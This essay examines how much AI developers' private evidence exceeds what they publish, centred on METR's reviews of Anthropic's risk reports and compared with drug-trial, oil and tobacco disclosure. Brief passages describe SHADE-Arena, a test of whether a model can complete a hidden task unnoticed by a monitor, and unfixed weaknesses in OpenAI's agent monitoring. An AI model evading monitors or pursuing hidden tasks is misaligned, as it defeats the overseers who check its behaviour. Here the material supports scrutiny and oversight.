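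Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Eleven weeks of access greatly narrowed that gap for METR. The access also left METR knowing more than its readers, who have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

### Did METR use the unreleased models?

Accounts of the assessment differ on METR's access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says METR did not have unrestricted access, so it may have had some. Brinsa says METR neither asked for nor received access to try the models.

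*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which supports Brinsa. The list includes "benchmark scores for internal models", training metrics, forecasts and interviews, but not use of the models. For this assessment, METR therefore studied Anthropic's measurements of its unreleased models rather than making its own. If Anthropic had run a test badly, METR could have noticed only from the records or from what employees said.

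Including the scores of Anthropic's internal models raises the estimated acceleration in its progress from 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published in an earlier system card, to 1.9. The scores also make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate, which Mowshowitz argues a sceptic could say if only the public models were counted. Anthropic let METR publish this part of the evidence, so the difference is now public.

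### What outsiders had worked out already

Before November, close observers had drawn very different conclusions from Anthropic's public statements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic warned that the figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

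Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the figure to estimate how much more research each person was getting done. If the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Other METR staff disagreed. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Kwa and Greenblatt were estimating slightly different things, because a researcher who gets twice as much done may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

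Seeing only part of the private record could have misled outsiders even more. Brinsa reports that Anthropic staff, voting with emoji in informal Slack polls, said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If only the polls had leaked, readers might have concluded that the company was hiding a twelvefold acceleration.

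### Two versions of the August risk report

METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, so their conclusions can be compared directly. The public version is 186 pages long and says that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used numbers from the private text to calculate the speed-up for one of the company's main measures and got 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

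The figure of 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2. The public and private versions differ more in how sure they sound about whether Anthropic had doubled its pace. A reader of the public sentence would probably have thought the company was some way short of doubling it, while a reader of the private one would have thought it might have done so.

The public wording is reasonably defensible because it agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, and the company believed that if the estimate was wrong, it was probably too high. In the public report, Anthropic also said it was less confident in the assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning models scored too well for the tests to register further improvement (Benzinga, 2026).

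METR's November estimate doesn't prove the August sentence false, either. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had doubled, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is still below two. This calculation is rough, and METR measured how fast the models improved, whereas the August sentence was about the speed of research.

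The wording matters because Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, went further in November and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The company had said in its amended prospectus that it might reach that point "imminently".

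In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he had doubted the value of such documents but changed his mind because he found almost all of the public report new and some of it alarming. His view was conditional on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst, which no outsider could check.

### Why counting redactions can mislead

Earlier reviews reported far fewer redactions. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's first report of this kind and called the redactions "relatively small". They covered how the company filtered training data and trained its models, how successive models differed, and the state of some internal research. METR judged the redactions justified on balance, but recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted information on how Claude Opus 4 differed from its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, and its successor, Opus 4.1. The final public report described the kinds of evidence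 METR had received, without giving the figures.

OpenAI removed little from METR's evaluation of its GPT-5 model. Sato, of METR, listed the cuts: details of a checklist that OpenAI had filled in, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. None of these cuts affected METR's conclusions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, found five redactions. Anthropic labelled four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR thought publishing the redacted text would do Anthropic some harm and tell the public little, though it believed some of the information in one passage could safely be published. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

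But a count of redactions leaves out the answers that Anthropic gave METR in private for the same review, some of which bore directly on claims in the report. Anthropic had scanned its training exercises for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff had then checked those by hand, which METR found largely reassuring. Anthropic also said that there were methodological problems in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests how well a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing. The model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested.

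Anthropic had never included either fact in the report, so neither appeared as a redaction. Readers learned about both only because METR mentioned them.

The next review found no redactions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that this section of the February report nevertheless relied substantially on unpublished evidence. The most important item was a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. According to Anthropic's summary, none believed it met the threshold.

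METR had the questionnaire, in which the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would therefore have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Five of the 16 first chose a higher answer. Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify their answers, and the missing answer that it counted as a "no" came from one of them. The system card had already disclosed that five people gave higher answers, so Anthropic did not hide the disagreement. But readers need the wording of the question to see how little the summary rules out.

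Redactions therefore measure only what a company removes from a text it drafted for others to read. The jump from five passages to a majority of the best evidence does not show that Anthropic became more secretive during 2026, because the November assessment was about the speed of research, so the evidence was bound to concern training methods, and METR had seen much more of it. When an evaluator gets deeper access, the measured gap can grow even if the public learns more than before.

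### How long does the public wait?

Delay is the easiest of the four measures to put a number on, as long as someone publishes both dates. These cases differ in what the public was waiting for:

| What existed in private | Date | What became public | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 | August 2022 | The model's release | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Anthropic's staff were using an early Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | The model's announcement | 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
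| Anthropic's models as they stood in mid-July | 15 July 2026 | The August risk report | 14 August 2026 | 30 days |
| The more doubtful private wording of that report | 14 August 2026 | METR's account of it | 5 November 2026 | 83 days |
| Weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents | 21 July 2026 | A report by METR and Redwood Research | 22 October 2026 | 93 days |

METR completed its observations on Mythos 5.2 and published them 47 days later, a delay in the same range. A wait of one to three months seems common for this kind of material in 2026, but the cases come from two companies that chose to reveal the dates, so they can't establish an industry average.

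Some of these delays had a good purpose. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally and spent part of those seven months testing it and making it safer. Details of the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring could have helped an attacker or a misbehaving model. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. The purpose of the 83-day wait for the more cautious August wording is less clear, since METR could eventually quote it.

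A delay of the same length also hides more progress as research speeds up. If Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before, 42 days of internal use cover as much progress as 84 days used to. Brinsa adds that a model may already be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation. Anthropic's chart of code written per employee marks the date staff got access to Mythos Preview separately from its release date, which makes sense because a model can affect the company's work as soon as staff can use it.

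The table leaves out the longest delays because it includes only what eventually became public. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so there is no release date to measure from, and outsiders know about its test results mainly from a newspaper report. For models that Anthropic had not released, METR used the date most employees got access, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

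Sometimes a fact comes out late because the company didn't know it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report of the same name, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so its public and private records were both wrong for much of that time.

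### Antidepressant trials, where researchers had the full list

None of the AI cases gives a complete count of what companies tested and what they published, but drug trials come closer. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the US must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results, whether or not it publishes them in a journal. FDA reviewers then analyse the data using the plan the company filed before the trial began.

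Turner and colleagues used these reviews in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008) to identify 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They searched for a journal article about each trial, then compared the conclusions of each article they found with the FDA's conclusions about the same trial.

| The FDA's verdict | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
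|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| Total | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

The published articles reported success in 48 of 51 trials (94%), while the FDA had counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51%).

Unpublished trials explain only about half of that difference. The FDA judged 37 of the 51 published trials positive, or 73%. Leaving the other trials unpublished therefore raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and favourable reporting of disappointing trials accounted for the rest of the increase. Measuring secrecy only by counting unpublished trials would miss this second effect.

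The published trials also made the drugs look stronger. Researchers often express a drug's benefit as an effect size, the difference between the drug and a placebo divided by how much patients vary. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journal articles, about a third higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. Each of the 12 drugs still beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials. A doctor who relied on the journals would have been right that the drugs worked, but would have overestimated a modest benefit when weighing it against the side effects.

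The study could not determine who was responsible. Companies may not have submitted the disappointing trials, or journals may have turned them down.

Turner and another group of colleagues repeated the exercise in 2022 with four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013. They were tested in 30 trials with 13,747 patients, and the FDA judged 15 of the trials positive. Published articles matched the FDA's judgment on all 15 of those and on 7 of the other 15 (47%). That is still poor, but the figure for the older drugs was about one in ten. The exaggeration in effect size also halved, from 0.10 to 0.05.

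Meanwhile, leading medical journals had begun to refuse trials that weren't publicly registered in advance, and in 2007 Congress expanded the legal requirements to register trials and report results. Those rules may well have caused the improvement, though four drugs are too few to prove it.

AI has no equivalent of the FDA's list. A company could probably produce something like it, since Anthropic gave METR 212 benchmark scores for one model. But the list would need a rule for when a rerun counts as a new test, because an AI team can run a test dozens of times with different settings in an afternoon. Drug trials seldom raise this problem because they are slow and expensive.

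### What ExxonMobil told different readers

A company can also publish its findings in one place and cast doubt on them in another. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compares the positions of 187 documents from 1977 to 2014 on whether climate change is real and caused by humans. The documents included scientific papers, internal documents and "advertorials", paid opinion pieces in The New York Times.

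Supran and Oreskes found that 83% of ExxonMobil's peer-reviewed papers and 80% of its internal documents accepted that climate change is real and caused by humans. Only 12% of its advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt. They concluded that ExxonMobil had contributed to climate science but misled the public about it.

ExxonMobil's papers and internal documents agreed closely, so anyone who read the right journals could find the basic science. Far more people read The New York Times, and they got a different message. An AI company could produce a similar gap without any secret documents by putting a warning deep in a system card and leaving it out of its advertising.

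ExxonMobil rejected the study and invited people to read the documents for themselves. In 2020 its research vice-president, Vijay Swarup, published a formal reply in the same journal. One of his main objections was that the study had compared what one company knew with what another said, because Exxon and Mobil were separate until 1999. Much of the early science came from Exxon, and many of the advertorials came from Mobil. In response, Supran and Oreskes analyzed more advertorials and concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public.

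The objection is partly valid for the original percentages, which pooled the companies. It is much weaker for the later analysis and for advertorials from after the merger. Researchers also had to judge what position each text took. The internal documents were those that had become public, many of them through journalists, and were not a random sample of the company's files.

### The tobacco archive

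The largest collection of this kind, by volume, comes from the tobacco industry. Lawsuits in the 1990s and a 1998 settlement with 46 US states forced cigarette companies to make their internal files public. The University of California, San Francisco, now holds more than 14 million tobacco documents online. Reading them all at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 80 years.

Most of the archive would be dull to read, because it contains invoices, duplicates and press cuttings as well as research, and any large company would have millions of similar papers. The files were damaging because a much smaller number of documents contradicted the industry's public statements. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for the company and reported that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The following January, cigarette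 makers stated in an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that there was no proof that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer.

The statement about proof and the statement about a link could both be literally true in 1954. Over the next decades the evidence became overwhelming, but the industry kept disputing it. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had defrauded the public about the dangers of smoking.

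### Whose files get opened?

Tobacco and oil companies are a poor guide to how ordinary companies behave, because outsiders saw their files only after they already suspected something. Suppose that 10 companies in 100 are hiding a serious danger, and that lawsuits and leaks open the files of 8 of those 10 and 4 of the other 90. Two thirds of the companies whose files are opened will then show evidence of concealment, although only a tenth of all the companies are hiding a danger.

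Lawyers who obtain millions of pages in discovery also select from them. They show a jury the few pages that help their case, and newspapers quote those pages. The worst known cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating the average gap between private and public records, though this selection doesn't make the documents false or excuse a company whose own papers contradict its advertising.

The archives can also be biased in the opposite direction, because they omit companies that destroyed their records or that nobody thought to sue.

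Evaluations by invitation have the opposite problem, because a company with something terrible to hide is less likely to invite anyone in. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, so the November assessment may describe one of the more open companies, despite the redactions. The antidepressant study largely avoids both problems, because the FDA had every trial that companies had registered for those drugs, whether or not anyone suspected the companies of anything. Its main limitation here is that it covers only drugs the FDA approved, and companies may have published even less about the ones that failed.

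### What can an outsider infer from silence?

Suppose 100 AI companies have each released a model, and a reader wants to know about one safety test. 80 of the companies ran it, though the reader doesn't know that. Of those, 64 got a good result and 16 a bad one. Publishing is a nuisance even when the result is good, so only 40 of the 64 publish. Of the 16 with a bad result, 2 publish.

| | Published | Silent |
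|---|---|---|
| Good result | 40 | 24 |
| Bad result | 2 | 14 |
| No test | 0 | 20 |

Of the 58 companies that published no result, 38 (about two thirds) ran the test and 14 (about a quarter) got a bad result. It would therefore usually be wrong to assume that a silent company skipped the test, or that it is hiding a bad result. Silence raises the chance of a bad result from 16% to 24%, which is reason to ask a company about its results but hardly enough to accuse it of hiding a bad one.

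These numbers are invented, and real ones would vary by test. Economic models of disclosure imply that a missing result is much more suspicious when nearly every developer runs the test and publishing the result has almost no downside. A company that suddenly stopped publishing a score would also deserve a closer look, because readers know it can run the test. But the reason may be innocent, such as the test having become too easy to be worth reporting.

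The size of a company's private record is almost no reason to suspect it of hiding something. Every company that tests its models keeps far more than it publishes, and a careful company may keep the most, because it runs more tests and saves more of the results. A statement from someone who has seen both the private and public versions is much better evidence. Readers had reason to worry less about five redactions when METR said they had little effect on its conclusions. In November, METR said that the missing evidence was central, which was a reason to be less confident in the published estimate.

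Outsiders sometimes can't tell why information is missing from the public record. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The split might have been embarrassing, too useful to competitors, or too much work to calculate. Readers of METR's report at least know that the question was asked and not answered. If Anthropic had cancelled a similar check by its own staff, the public would probably never have heard of it.

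The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena documents from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena would let legislators read the evidence that METR had to leave out.
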